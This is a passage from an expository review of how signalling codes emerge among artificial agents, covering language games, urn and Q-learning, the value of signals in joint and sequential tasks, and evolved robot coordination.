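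The objection is stronger against the naming game, where the hearer receives the meaning itself. *Semantic Generalisation and the Inference of Meaning* compares this transfer to telepathy and argues that it leaves agents little reason to develop signals. The guessing game avoids this extreme because pointing shows only the object. Pointing is also more limited than words. An agent can point to a shape on a board, but it is much less clear how it would point to the moment when its partner should lift.

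Finally, the agents try to be understood because, as Steels acknowledges, the experiment assumes that they want to cooperate. Steels suggests that the game could form part of a larger setting in which survival depends on communication, but the Talking Heads had no such setting. Although the experiment used cameras, Wagner and colleagues class it with simulations in which agents only exchange signals, because its agents do nothing else. Nolfi adds in *Emergence of Communication in Embodied Agents* that the designers also wrote by hand the routines that divide an image into objects, invent a word when the speaker has none, and store a new word when the hearer meets one. Nolfi notes that the experiment was not meant to show communication arising from a collective task. Steels and Vogt likewise said of an earlier version with mobile robots, in *Grounding adaptive language games in robotic agents*,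 that they assumed communication already existed and studied how words become connected to what a robot senses.

Agents designed in this way never face the starting problem. In a guessing game, the speaker always sends a word and the hearer always treats it as a word for something in view, so the agents only have to work out which word goes with which meaning. Steels's rule solves this later problem well.

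### Learning words without pointing

Pointing, one of these supports, is partly dispensable. In *Establishing Communication Systems without Explicit Meaning Transmission*, Smith let two agents form their own categories, much as Steels's agents did. In each exchange, both saw the same five objects, and the speaker sent a word for a feature that distinguished one of them from the rest. The hearer never learned which object the speaker had chosen, and neither agent learned whether the exchange had worked.

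The hearer instead links the word to every feature that would single out any one of the five objects, and it counts these links. If it first hears the word when "large", "left" and "dark" would each single out an object, and then hears it again when only "large" and "red" would, it has made five links, two of them to "large". It therefore gives "large" a confidence of 2/5 and each of the other features 1/5. The gap between "large" and the others widens as the hearer sees more scenes. When the agent speaks, it uses its own memory in place of its partner's and chooses a word that it would itself interpret correctly. This is the obverter rule without access to the rest of the population.

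When each agent had five kinds of measurement available, the success rate rose quickly to about 90 per cent of exchanges and stayed there. A hearer picking one of the five objects at random would succeed 20 per cent of the time. With a hundred kinds of measurement, the success rate levelled off much lower. The agents refined their categories separately, and their success closely followed the proportion of meanings with words that they had in common.

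They also accumulated synonyms. Suppose one agent invents a word for a very narrow category that its partner lacks. The partner can only link the word to a category of its own, usually a broader one that both agents have. As the partner keeps using the word in the broader sense, the inventor's link shifts to that sense too. The inventor then has to make up another word for its narrow category, and that word drifts in the same way. After 1,000 exchanges, one agent understood five words as the same broad meaning, and the other understood six. Steels's agents would have reduced these to one by lowering the scores of the unused words after each success, but Smith's agents had no such rule.

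Vogt and Coumans call this kind of learning "selfish", because the agents do not check that they mean the same thing. Smith's result shows that a pair can come close to a working vocabulary without corrections. It is weaker evidence about larger groups, in which many agents invent words independently. Even without corrections, the hearer still knows from the rest of the script that each string of letters is a word and that it refers to one of the five objects in front of it.

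## The view that signals come from reward on a shared task

Smith's agents received no corrections, but they knew that each string of letters was a word for one of the objects in front of them. Researchers who explain signals by reward don't assume even this knowledge. They hold that a reward for succeeding at a task together is enough to start a code, even if the agents have no wish to communicate, no teacher and no access to each other's meanings. At first, a call is only a noise that one agent can make and the other can hear. When a noise happens to come before a success, both agents become slightly more likely to repeat what they did, and these repetitions build up into a code.

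The philosopher Brian Skyrms applied this idea to Lewis's signalling games, and many computer scientists now train agents on the same principle. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of their work, describes the usual arrangement, in which agents share one reward, communicate only to earn it, and start with symbols that have no meaning. The agents need not know that they are communicating. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* assumes only that players remember their own past results and prefer a better payoff.

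### Learning by drawing from urns

In the simplest version, each agent keeps a separate tally for each thing it can observe. The tally gives every available act a weight, which starts at 1 and grows by the amount of reward the act earns. The agent then chooses act i with probability

pᵢ = qᵢ / Σⱼ qⱼ

where qᵢ is the weight of act i and the sum runs over all the available acts. The chance of an act is therefore its accumulated reward divided by the total. Game theorists call this Roth–Erev learning, after the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev. Barrett and Zollman (2008), in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, trace it to the psychologist Richard Herrnstein, who proposed that individuals choose a behaviour in proportion to what it has earned them.

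If every reward is 1, the weights are whole numbers, and we can picture them as balls in urns. Take the two agents carrying the table to a door. A door on the left is situation 1 and a door on the right is situation 2. The high call is signal A, the low call is signal B, and acts 1 and 2 are steps towards the left and right door. The sender has one urn for each situation, which starts with an A ball and a B ball. The receiver has one urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act. Each agent draws a ball at random from the urn that matches what it sees or hears. It then puts the ball back and, if the agents succeeded, adds another of the same kind.

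The first round succeeds with probability 1/2. Suppose situation 1 occurs, the sender sends signal A and the receiver chooses act 1. The sender's urn for situation 1 now contains two A balls and one B ball, and the receiver's urn for signal A contains two balls for act 1 and one for act 2. The other two urns have not changed. The chances in the second round are as follows.

| Situation | Success through signal A | Success through signal B | Total |
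|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 | 11/18 |
| 2 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 5/12 |

The two situations are equally likely, so the overall chance of success is the average of 11/18 and 5/12, which is 37/72, or about 0.514. One success has raised it by little more than one percentage point, because the pair's improvement in situation 1 is mostly offset by a decline in situation 2, where the sender still uses A half the time and the receiver now tends to answer A with act 1.

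Urn learners use less information than they could. With only two situations, a receiver that fails could infer that the other act was right, and so learn as much as it would from a correction. An urn learner doesn't make this inference, because its urns don't change after a failure.

### How a small lead becomes a code

Given the possible outcomes of the second round, a second success is about twice as likely to support the first as to cancel it.

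| Second round | Probability | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Success with situation 1, signal A, act 1 (supports the first) | 16/72 | 0.531 |
| Success with situation 2, signal B, act 2 (supports the first) | 9/72 | 0.556 |
| Success with situation 1, signal B, act 1 (cancels the first) | 6/72 | 0.500 |
| Success with situation 2, signal A, act 2 (cancels the first) | 6/72 | 0.500 |
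| Failure | 35/72 | 0.514 |

The successes that support the first success have a total probability of 25/72, and those that cancel it have a total probability of 12/72. Pairing signal B with situation 2 gives the biggest gain, because it adds the missing half of the code. On average, the chance of success rises to about 0.521. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* proves that the expected payoff of urn learners never falls on average from one round to the next, however many situations and signals the game has.

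The proof that this process always produces a code in the two-situation game dates from 2009 and is due to Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal*. Let a and b be the numbers of A and B balls in the sender's urn for situation 1, and c and d the numbers in its urn for situation 2. The receiver adds a ball whenever the sender does, so its urns contain the same four numbers: a balls for act 1 and c for act 2 in the urn for A, and b for act 1 and d for act 2 in the urn for B. The chance of success is then

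1/2 + (ad − bc)² / [2(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

After the first success, a is 2 and the other numbers are 1, so the formula gives 1/2 + 1/72, or 37/72 again. The quantity ad − bc measures how far the pair leans towards one code. It is positive if the sender is more likely to use A in situation 1 than in situation 2, negative if it is less likely, and zero if it is equally likely in both. At zero, the calls carry no information and the pair is guessing. Because the formula squares this quantity, a pair that starts with equal urns never does worse than guessing.

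Argiento and colleagues first show that the lean, measured in proportions instead of numbers of balls, grows on average in its current direction. The proportions can therefore settle only at one of the two signalling systems or at a state with no lean. A state with no lean is unstable, and the small random shifts in the proportions after each success are large enough to move the pair away from it. This argument would fail if a situation or a signal accounted for a smaller and smaller share of the successes and the random shifts died away. Argiento and colleagues ruled out this case, the hardest part of the proof, by comparing the process with a simpler urn that mathematicians already understood.

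With probability 1, the proportion of successful rounds approaches 1. If all urns start with one ball of each kind, the two codes are equally likely to emerge. Failures always remain possible because the wrong balls never leave the urns, but their share shrinks toward zero. After nine successes with each pairing of one code and none with the other, a pair of agents succeeds 83 per cent of the time. After 99 successes with each pairing, it succeeds 98 per cent of the time.

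The theorem also covers urns that start with other numbers of balls, although one code may then be more likely than the other. The sender may even favour one code at the start while the receiver favours the other. Two obverters that learned from a population with such mismatched habits misunderstood each other every time. Urn learners avoid this because each success shifts both agents towards the same code.

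The guarantee holds for two equally likely situations, and urn learners sometimes get stuck when there are more situations or when one is much more common. It also gives no limit on how long learning takes, which depends partly on the starting weights. If every urn had started with ten balls of each kind, the first success would have raised the chance of success only from 0.5 to 0.5003.

People seem to learn such codes faster. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021) draws on an experiment by Cochran and Barrett in which people appeared to keep a choice as long as it worked and to change it only after several failures in a row. This rule, like urn learning, uses only success and failure, so the experiment supports the claim that reward can be enough, but not the claim that people learn by accumulating weights. The urn model is useful mainly because it is simple.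 Barrett and Zollman report the argument that if learners this crude can develop a code, one is even more plausible among learners with better strategies, or where one signal stands out as the natural choice. They add that making the situations equally likely helps the learners.

### When the reward comes later

In the door game, the reward comes right after the receiver's step. In most physical tasks, several acts come between a signal and the reward, and the agent has to work out which of them deserve credit. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, solves this problem for a single learner.

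For every state x and act a, the agent keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the total discounted reward it will receive if it takes act a in state x and then acts as well as it can. Suppose the act brings a reward r and leads to a new state y. As Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, write it, the agent then updates its estimate by the rule

Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α [r + γ maxᵦ Q(y, b)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. As before, γ is the discount factor, and the last term is the estimated value of the best act b in the new state. Because of this term, an act that brings no reward can still get credit if it leads to a state that the agent has already learned to value.

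A message can be such an act. In reinforced inter-agent learning, a method from *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016), each agent chooses a move and a message at every step. Other agents can observe the message, but it has no direct effect on the world or on the reward. Each agent learns values for its messages in the same way as for its moves, using a neural network that estimates them from what the agent sees, its memory of earlier steps and the messages it has received. Because the network values moves and messages separately, an agent with five moves and four messages needs nine estimates in each state, instead of one for each of the twenty combinations. *The Size of Message Set Needed for the Optimal Communication Policy* (Kasai, Kobayashi and Shinohara) describes an earlier method by the same researchers in which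 agents also learned what to send and how to act at the same time. That method improved the agents' coordination.

The wiped table shows how credit for a reward reaches earlier actions. Suppose one agent has just finished wiping, while its partner waits in the kitchen with the plates and cannot see the table. The wiper can call or keep quiet. If the partner then comes, the wiper steps aside, the partner sets down the plates, and both agents receive a reward of 1. If the partner stays in the kitchen, the round ends with no reward. Let α be 1/2 and γ be 0.9, and let every estimate start at 0. If the wiper calls and the partner comes in four rounds in a row, the wiper's estimates change as follows.

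| After round | Value of calling when the table is clean | Value of stepping aside when the partner comes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 |

In the first round, calling gains no value, because it earns no reward itself and leads to a state that the wiper does not yet value. Only stepping aside, which comes just before the reward, gains value. In the second round, the call leads to a state worth 0.5, which the discount reduces to 0.45, and the learning rate adds half of that to the call's value. Each further step between the call and the reward would delay the credit by at least one more round.

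The wiper's estimate for staying silent changes by the same rule. Suppose the partner comes with probability p after a call and with probability q after silence. The values of calling and silence approach 0.9p and 0.9q, so the wiper has a reason to call only if p is larger than q. If the partner ignores calls, the values are equal and the wiper has no reason to call, which is the starting problem again. Reward can still solve it because both agents explore. If the partner happens to come after a few calls and the plates go down, its estimate for coming when it hears a call rises too. It comes more often after calls, which makes calling more valuable to the wiper. The partner must also have some reason to stay in the kitchen when it hears nothing, or it would come every time.

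A failure lowers the value of an action here, whereas in urn learning it removes no balls. If the partner ignores the call in the fifth round, the value of calling falls from 0.619 to 0.309. This helps agents drop bad habits, but it also punishes a sender whose message was useful and whose partner had not yet learned to respond. Foerster and colleagues point out that the sender is then less likely to try that message again, so rewards are rare until the agents happen to send and interpret messages in matching ways.

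Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning finds the best actions with probability 1 if the agent stores its estimates in a table, keeps trying every action in every state, and reduces its learning rate suitably. Their proof assumes that the rules of the environment stay the same, which is not true when a partner is also learning. Foerster and colleagues therefore did not let their agents learn from stored records of earlier play, because the partner would have changed since then. They note that separate Q-learners have often done well in practice, but no theorem guarantees that a pair of them will develop a shared code. They also built a second method that uses centralised training to pass gradients from the receiver's network to the sender's, so its successes are not evidence that reward alone is enough to produce signals.

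### A reason for the sender to bother

Proponents of this view think it explains why an agent would produce an informative signal, which learning by observation does not. An observer can learn that others call A in situation 1, but this gives it no reason to call A itself. Oliphant's simulations needed a special arrangement to favour good senders, and Steels assumed that agents wanted to cooperate. If agents share a reward, the sender gains whenever the receiver acts on better information. The wiper learns to signal for the same reason it learns to step aside. *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication* describes agents that learn to signal this way as having no "will" for communication.

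*Low-Bandwidth Communication Emerges Naturally in Multi-Agent Learning Systems* (2020) connects this argument to biology. Signalling theory holds that communication lasts only if all parties benefit from it, and reinforcement learning preserves behaviour that increases expected reward. In both cases, a code persists because it benefits all parties, even though no agent is trying to create one.

Lewis games are weak evidence on this point because their players can do better than guessing only by communicating. *Emergence of Communication and Cooperative Behavior by Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a better test. Two agents on a straight track were each rewarded for entering the other's territory and penalized for colliding. Neither communication nor cooperation was strictly necessary, but agents that could switch on a light and see the other's light came to use the lights as signals,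 so they avoided collisions and both collected rewards. Different pairs gave the lights different meanings. Among agents with a working memory, one sometimes became the signaller and the other the follower. The experimenters had supplied the lights, which had no competing use in the game, so the agents did not have to discover a channel, but they were not rewarded for communication itself.

Reward can also reach agents that know very little about the task. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, describes a chain in which a sender sees the situation and signals to an intermediary, which then signals to a receiver. The intermediary earns the same reward as the others if the receiver acts correctly, even though it neither sees the situation nor performs the final act. In another of Skyrms's games, one sender signals to two receivers, and everyone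 earns the reward only if both receivers do their part. Argiento and colleagues simulated urn learning in both games, and the agents always learned to signal. In Skyrms's own simulations, which used evolution instead of learning, the chain took much longer to form than the other codes. It formed faster if the sender and receiver already had codes from earlier games, because the intermediary then only had to translate between them.

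The argument from motive is convincing for tasks that reward everyone involved. For simulated agents, the programmer supplies the motive by giving them a shared reward. In some physical tasks, the reward is shared without a programmer, because two agents who must lift a table together either both succeed or both fail. But a monkey's alarm call mainly benefits others, so a theory based on reward still has to explain what the caller gains.

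Reward can also discourage a first signal if signalling carries a penalty. Skyrms considers a game with two signals, only one of which carries a penalty. The other could be silence. Suppose a call reduces the sender's reward by 0.3 and a working code requires a call in half the rounds. The code would then earn the sender 0.85 per round on average, compared with 0.5 if the sender stays silent and the receiver guesses. But while the receiver ignores the calls, a sender that makes them in half the rounds earns only 0.35, so it learns to stay silent. Skyrms shows that if listening also carries a penalty and one situation is more common than the other, silence can be stable, because an agent that starts signalling or listening alone does strictly worse. It is therefore most reasonable to hope that chance will produce a first success when the penalty for calling is small.

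Reward and observation may also play different roles. Spike and colleagues rebuilt several supposedly incompatible models of learned signalling in a single framework and found that similar mechanisms drive them. Skyrms suggests that isolated individuals might invent a code by trial and error in repeated encounters, and that the code might then spread through a population by cultural evolution.

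## What parallel and serial tasks give agents to signal about

Agents that share a reward have a reason to signal only if signalling can raise that reward, which depends on the task. A signal helps if it carries information the partner cannot see and the partner would act differently after receiving it. The signal's value is the best average score the agents can reach with it minus the best they can reach without it. Two invented tasks, one parallel and one serial, illustrate the calculation.

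### Why a joint lift needs an answer

Agents A and B stand at opposite ends of a heavy table. Each is ready to lift with probability 1/2, and neither can tell whether the other is ready. The four combinations of ready and not ready each have probability 1/4. An agent that isn't ready can't lift. The pair scores 1 if both lift, 0 if neither lifts, and -1 if only one lifts, because the table tips.

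| Plan | Both ready | Only A ready | Only B ready | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever lifts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No calls; each agent lifts when ready | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1/4 |
| Only A calls; A lifts when ready, B lifts when ready and A has called | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both call; each lifts when ready and the other has called | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

Without signals, the best plan is not to lift the table. Lifting it occasionally doesn't help, because the score is then an average of the scores for lifting and not lifting.

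A call from A gives B all the information it needs, but the best score is still 0 because A lifts without knowing whether B is ready, and half the time B isn't. If the pair attempts the lift, A's call raises the score from −1/4 to 0, but never lifting also scores 0. The score rises to 1/4 only when B calls too.

This depends on the penalty for a lone lift. If the penalty is c instead of 1, lifting earns 1/4 − c/2 without calls, 1/4 − c/4 when only A calls, and 1/4 when both call. At c = 0.2 these come to 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, so the agents lose little by lifting without calls. One-way calls stop being worth anything once c reaches 1, the reward for a joint lift.

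The requirement is stricter if lone lifts must never happen. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, starts from the principle that if a fact has to hold whenever an agent acts, the agent has to know that fact when it acts. Otherwise the agent would also act in some situation that looks the same to it but in which the fact is false. "Know" means only that the agent's information rules out the fact being false, so even the switch of a bed lamp can know that the lamp is off.

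When agents A and B may only lift together, the principle implies that A must know that B is ready. Because they lift at the same moment, whatever A's lift requires, B's lift requires too, so B must know that A knows. A must then know that B knows this, and so on without end. Philosophers and computer scientists call this state common knowledge, and Moses proves that agents cannot act simultaneously without it, provided that each agent's information fully determines what it does.

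Two calls are enough to create common knowledge if calls always arrive immediately, but no number is enough if calls can go missing. The standard example is the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals win only if they attack together and can communicate only through messengers who may never arrive. Whoever sends the last message cannot know whether it got through. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* proves that the generals can attack only if it is common knowledge that they are attacking. *Common knowledge revisited* gives the consequence that a correct protocol never lets them attack if delivery isn't guaranteed and they would not attack without any messages.

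Agents that learn from reward are not bound by this, because they can take risks that raise their average reward. Suppose A calls when it is ready. If B is ready and hears the call, it answers and lifts, and A lifts if it hears the answer. If one message in ten is lost, the pair earns an average of 1/4 × 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.18. That is less than the 1/4 they would earn if every message arrived, but much better than leaving the table where it is.

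### Why a handover needs only one call

In the serial task, A wipes the table and B waits in the kitchen with the plates. A finishes at time 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. B has a clock but can't see the table, and gets one attempt to set the plates down. An attempt at time t earns 4 − t if A has finished and loses 2 if A hasn't.

Without a signal, B does best by waiting until time 3, when A must have finished, and earns 1. Trying at time 1 would earn −1/3 on average, and trying at time 2 would earn 2/3. If A signals "done" as soon as it finishes, B can start immediately and earn 3, 2 or 1, depending on when A finishes. This averages 2, so the signal raises B's average reward by 1. A reply from B would add nothing, because A has no decision left to make.

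We can also value each call separately. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (Amoh, Parker and Marrero, 2026) defines the value of a message as the increase in the receiver's best expected payoff compared with receiving a blank message. A call at time 1 raises B's best expected payoff from 1 to 3, so its value is 2. A call at time 2 has a value of 1, and a call at time 3 has no value because B was about to go anyway.

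A message can therefore be informative but useless. If A called out which cloth it had used, B would learn something new but set down the plates exactly as before. *When to Communicate* (2026) argues that communication is valuable because agents who observe different things hold different beliefs. That difference is necessary for a message to be useful, but it isn't enough. In the table lift, A's call removes B's uncertainty about A but does not increase the pair's reward.

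Longer sequences need more calls, but the calls still run in one direction. Suppose a third agent brings the food once the plates are down. Moses shows that the third agent must know that the second agent knew the table was clean, a condition called nested knowledge. A call of "plates down" is enough, because the second agent would not have set the plates down without knowing the table was clean. Three agents therefore need two calls. *The Shape of Reactive Coordination Tasks* (Ben-Zvi and Moses, 2013) starts from a theorem that, without a clock, agents can coordinate such a sequence only through a chain of messages that passes through them in order.

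### When agents can do without signals

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, analyze the general case of a team with a single shared reward. Communication makes no difference if every agent can see the whole situation, or if no agent sees anything, because then they have nothing to share. Between these extremes, if sending messages carries no penalty, no plan does better than telling everyone everything, because a team that shares everything can work out what the agents would have heard in a team that sometimes keeps quiet or lies, and act on that. It can therefore always do at least as well.

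Several ordinary features of a task move it towards the case in which everyone already sees enough.

If B can see A wiping, it can go as soon as A stops and earn 2 without a call. A's movement is a cue, so a signal is worth nothing. In the table lift, each agent has to see whether the other is ready. If only B can see A, the pair does no better than with one-way calls, and a call from B is worth the full 1/4. People seem to adjust to the value of a signal as they go along. Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, describe an experiment in which only one partner knew the goal of a joint action. That partner made her movements easier to read, and stopped doing so when the other's uncertainty fell.

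A finished part left in view works just as well as a visible partner. If B can see the clean table from the kitchen, it doesn't matter whether it can see A. *Communication in Reactive Multiagent Robotic Systems* (Balch and Arkin, 1994) measured how much this matters by simulating teams of one to five robots that carried objects back to a base, worked on objects where they lay, or covered a whole area, as in mowing a lawn. The robots' broadcasts and reactions were programmed, so the communication was not emergent. When robots could tell what state the others were in, they did 16 per cent better on average at carrying and 10 per cent better at working in place, but only 1 per cent better at mowing, where they could already see which grass had been cut.

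The effect varied widely around the averages, and in the carrying task it ranged from 5 per cent worse to 66 per cent better, depending on the numbers of robots and objects. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adds that agents that rely on marks in the environment often do worse than agents with a separate channel, partly because they can't easily distinguish deliberate marks from accidental ones. Marks are also of little use for a joint lift, since neither agent leaves one until it has started lifting, which is too late to coordinate the lift.

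A shared clock helps when the uncertainty is about time. If A always finished at time 2, B would go at time 2 without needing a call. Even in the original example, B earns its 1 only because it knows when time 3 has come. Clocks also make silence informative. If A calls as soon as it finishes and B has heard nothing by time 2, B knows that A will finish at time 3. Ben-Zvi and Moses treat such silence as a message, and show that agents who know how long messages can take may be able to coordinate without communicating directly. But a clock can't show whether a partner is ready to lift. It only lets two agents who are sure to be ready act at the same moment.

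A fixed convention on turns can replace signals too, but it can leave turns unused. For example, if a doorway fits one agent at a time, and A may use it at odd times and B at even times, they never collide and never need to signal. But if each agent independently has a load to carry through with probability 1/2 at any given time, the doorway is in use only half the time. If the agent whose turn it is could signal that it has no load, the other could go instead if it has a load, and the doorway would be in use three-quarters of the time.

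Finally, signaling may reduce the agents' reward by more than it helps. Suppose that each call in the wiping task reduces the pair's reward by k. For k below 1, A should call if it finishes at time 1 or 2. For k between 1 and 2, it should call only if it finishes at time 1, and above 2 it should never call. In the table lift, if A calls when ready and B answers when it is ready too, the agents make three-quarters of a call per round on average. The exchange is worthwhile only if the penalty per call is less than 1/3. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) distinguishes models that penalize each sender for its own message from models in which the agents swap messages and incur one penalty for the whole exchange. The second kind suits a joint lift better.

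Engineers have used simple versions of this calculation for some time. In a team program called STEAM, an agent that notices the job is done tells the others only if τ × C > c, where τ is the probability that somebody would otherwise fail to notice, C is the cost of the resulting confusion, and c is the cost of the message. If a partner would carry on pointlessly three times in ten, and C is 2, the message is worth sending when c is below 0.6. Pynadath and Tambe compared this rule with an exact calculation and found that STEAM sent unnecessary messages in a significant range of tasks.

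### Teams, chains and questions

Larger teams divide information and action in more ways. Besides the chain, Skyrms analyses several games in which everyone earns 1 if the job is done right and 0 otherwise. In one, two senders can each narrow four equally likely situations down to two, and a receiver that hears both can identify the situation. Another has four situations, one sender and two receivers, and each receiver must choose the right one of two acts. In a question-and-answer game, one player faces one of two problems and signals which, and the other then chooses what to look at and reports what it sees.

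We can use the payoffs to compare the best scores the agents can reach with no code, part of a code, and a full code.

| Task | No code | Part of the code | Whole code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two senders, one receiver | 1/4 | 1/2 (signals from one sender) | 1 |
| One sender, two receivers | 1/4 | 1/2 (signals to one receiver) | 1 |
| Question and answer | 1/2 | 3/4 (answers only) | 1 |
| Chain through an intermediary | 1/2 | 1/2 (signals from the sender only) | 1 |
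| Joint lift | 0 | 0 (calls from one agent only) | 1/4 |

A team can build a code in stages when a partial code already earns more reward. A receiver that understands one of two senders succeeds twice as often as before, even if the other sender's signals are still meaningless. The chain and the joint lift give no extra reward for a partial code. In the chain, if the intermediary ignores the sender, the receiver can only guess, however clear the sender's signals are.

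This may partly explain why the chain formed so slowly in Skyrms's simulations, but it can't be the whole reason, because the question-and-answer game was also very slow, even though answers alone would have helped there. Skyrms suggests that the chain was slow simply because the agents had to solve several coordination problems at once. Both the chain and the question-and-answer game evolved much more easily from ready-made parts.

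Several senders can be useful even if they all observe the same thing. In another of Skyrms's games, three senders each misjudge the situation one time in ten, and the receiver goes with the majority. The majority is wrong only when at least two senders are, which happens 2.8 per cent of the time. So an agent that sees the situation imperfectly may still gain from a partner's signal.

### A valuable signal that nobody has learned

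These calculations give the score of agents that already have a code and use it perfectly, so they don't show that learners will find the signals. Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive at once, without errors, and that everyone understands them. Goldman, Allen and Zilberstein (2006) note in *Learning to communicate in a decentralized environment* that if communication is free and mutually understood, planning for a team becomes equivalent to planning for a single agent. If agents misread each other, the same messages can cause failures, as when NASA's Climate Orbiter crashed because one team used metric units and another used imperial ones. The agents in their paper learn to interpret each other's messages while they work, but each one already knows what to do and what to send for every belief it might hold.

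Skyrms separates whether a signalling code is stable from whether agents will learn it. In each of the team games, the signalling systems are the only strict equilibria, which means that any agent that changes its rule alone does worse. A population that reaches such a code will therefore tend to keep it. The guarantee that urn learners will reach one covers only the smallest Lewis game.

Engineers who train neural networks face the same gap. Amoh and colleagues describe a failure they call apathy, in which the part of the system that estimates future reward doesn't use the messages, so the messages never improve. They prevent it by adding a penalty whenever the estimate is nearly the same with and without a message. They also reward messages that change what the receiver does. Their agents, which also had centralised training, earned four to six times the reward of earlier methods on a health-care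 task. This is good evidence that the messages were useful, but not that the agents would have developed them unaided.

*Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a more direct comparison, in a cooperative task that agents without messages failed to learn. Agents that chose their messages by reward, as they chose their other actions, did learn to communicate, but they learned more slowly and reached lower final scores than agents that learned messages as part of learning to model the world. The paper attributes this to reward learners having to learn to send and interpret messages at the same time.

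In *The Limited Utility of Communication in Simple Organisms*, Scheutz and Schermerhorn simulated simple foraging agents and found that communication brought only limited benefits and did harm in some environments. A team that never develops signals may have failed to learn, or it may have had no use for them. To tell which, one first has to work out how much signaling would help.

Signalling costs can even help a code to start, if they vary with the situation. In one of Skyrms's examples, one signal is free in the first situation and costs 0.3 in the second, and the other signal has the reverse costs. A sender whose signals are ignored will still choose the free one each time, so its signals differ between the situations and a receiver can learn from them. However, if the agents have already settled on the opposite code, they can get stuck using the costly signal every time.

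## The view that signals grow out of useful behaviour

Researchers who study animal behaviour avoid the starting problem by arguing that at least one half of a code already exists. An agent about to lift a heavy table bends its knees whether or not anyone is watching. Its partner can learn to lift when the knees bend, because the two are then likely to lift together. After that, an agent that bends more deeply or a moment earlier gets help more reliably. The same can happen in a serial task. An agent that has finished wiping a table drops its cloth into a bucket, and its partner in the kitchen learns that the splash means the table is clean. The agent may then start to drop the cloth from higher up, which makes a louder splash. The bend and the splash begin as cues and become signals, and each step is useful as soon as it happens.

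Biologists use the term *ritualization* for this reshaping of an act for its effect on others. In *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels* (2001), Matt Quinn pointed out that simulations of the time could not show it, because they gave agents signals that did nothing except signal and sensors that detected nothing except signals. Neither could be useful before communication existed, so the simulations could not explain why an agent would have either. The same limitation applies to most models that train agents by reward and give them a separate message channel.

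### Two robots and no channel

Quinn simulated pairs of small cylindrical robots with two wheels and eight infrared sensors, which detect objects up to 5 centimetres away. A pair had ten seconds to move 25 centimetres without colliding or losing sensor contact, and both robots received the same score. A robot could not just drive off, because its partner would lose track of it. The robots also could not match their headings, because a cylinder looks the same from every side. One had to lead and the other follow, and nothing in the design determined which robot would lead.

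A genetic algorithm evolved the neural networks that controlled the robots. In 27 of 30 runs, the population came to solve the task almost perfectly, always with a leader and a follower. In one of these runs, which Quinn studied closely, both robots begin by turning anticlockwise on the spot. The first to face its partner drives up close and edges back and forth. When the partner has turned far enough, it reverses away and the first robot follows.

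To check that the hovering caused the reversing, Quinn traced the connections in the network. A turning robot first detects its partner with a left-side sensor. If this sensor stays at or near its maximum for three time steps in a row, the robot reverses. If the partner is not that close, the robot keeps turning until a front sensor detects the partner, then drives forward and starts to hover. The same network can therefore produce either role.

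The behaviours that make up this exchange first served other purposes. By generation 20, the robots only drove in a straight line, which scored a little because it moved the pair. Between generations 50 and 100, they evolved to stop or turn when something came close. After that, two robots that met head-on got stuck, each alternately moving forward and backing off. This early hovering was a by-product of driving forward and avoiding collisions.

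Around generation 110, some robots began to reverse when a partner stayed close for a while. The partner, no longer blocked, followed them. Reversing was useful only because the partner already drove forward. For about 260 generations, the population contained both robots that reversed and robots that did not, and two robots of the same type stayed stuck. Meanwhile, robots that sensed nothing began to circle, which made close encounters more likely. The final routine took another thousand generations to develop.

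Arranz, Noble and Silverman, in *The origins of communication revisited* (2011), repeated the experiment with different sensors and with simple if-then rules instead of neural networks. Very similar behaviour evolved, so the result does not depend on the details of Quinn's robots. But they doubted that the robots were communicating. They compare two drivers who each pick up a passenger. One circles the block until the passenger notices the car and comes out, and the other honks three times. Only the honk is an act shaped to convey something. In their runs, the robots' movements changed little once the strategy had appeared. When they added sensor noise and a little memory, a few runs produced a longer movement, two steps forward and two back, but there was no general trend. They called the behaviour "at best a borderline case" of signalling. Nolfi also questions whether this is communication.

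Exaggeration would be good evidence that an act is a signal, but it isn't necessary. The test is whether the act became common because of its effect on a partner that responds to it. Quinn's history meets this test fairly well, because once some robots reversed, others evolved ways to trigger that reaction. The case is weaker for the repeated experiment, where the two robots may only be using each other's cues.

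### Which half comes first

Quinn showed that a signal can arise without a ready-made channel, but not what makes this likely. In *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, Richard Blythe and Thomas Scott-Phillips (2014) tested this with the food-seeking agents that carry lights. Evolution sets four numbers for each agent:

- *brightness*, how readily it uses its light
- *contrast*, how closely its use of the light depends on food
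- *mobility*, how readily it moves
- *directionality*, how strongly it heads towards lights

The strength of the sender's half of the code is brightness times contrast, and the strength of the receiver's half is mobility times directionality. An agent with a brightness of 1 and a contrast of 0 flashes at random, so the sender's half of its code has a strength of 0. Communication exists when both products are close to 1. Each agent could see only the lights of agents with the same four values as its own, so it had nothing to gain from misleading others.

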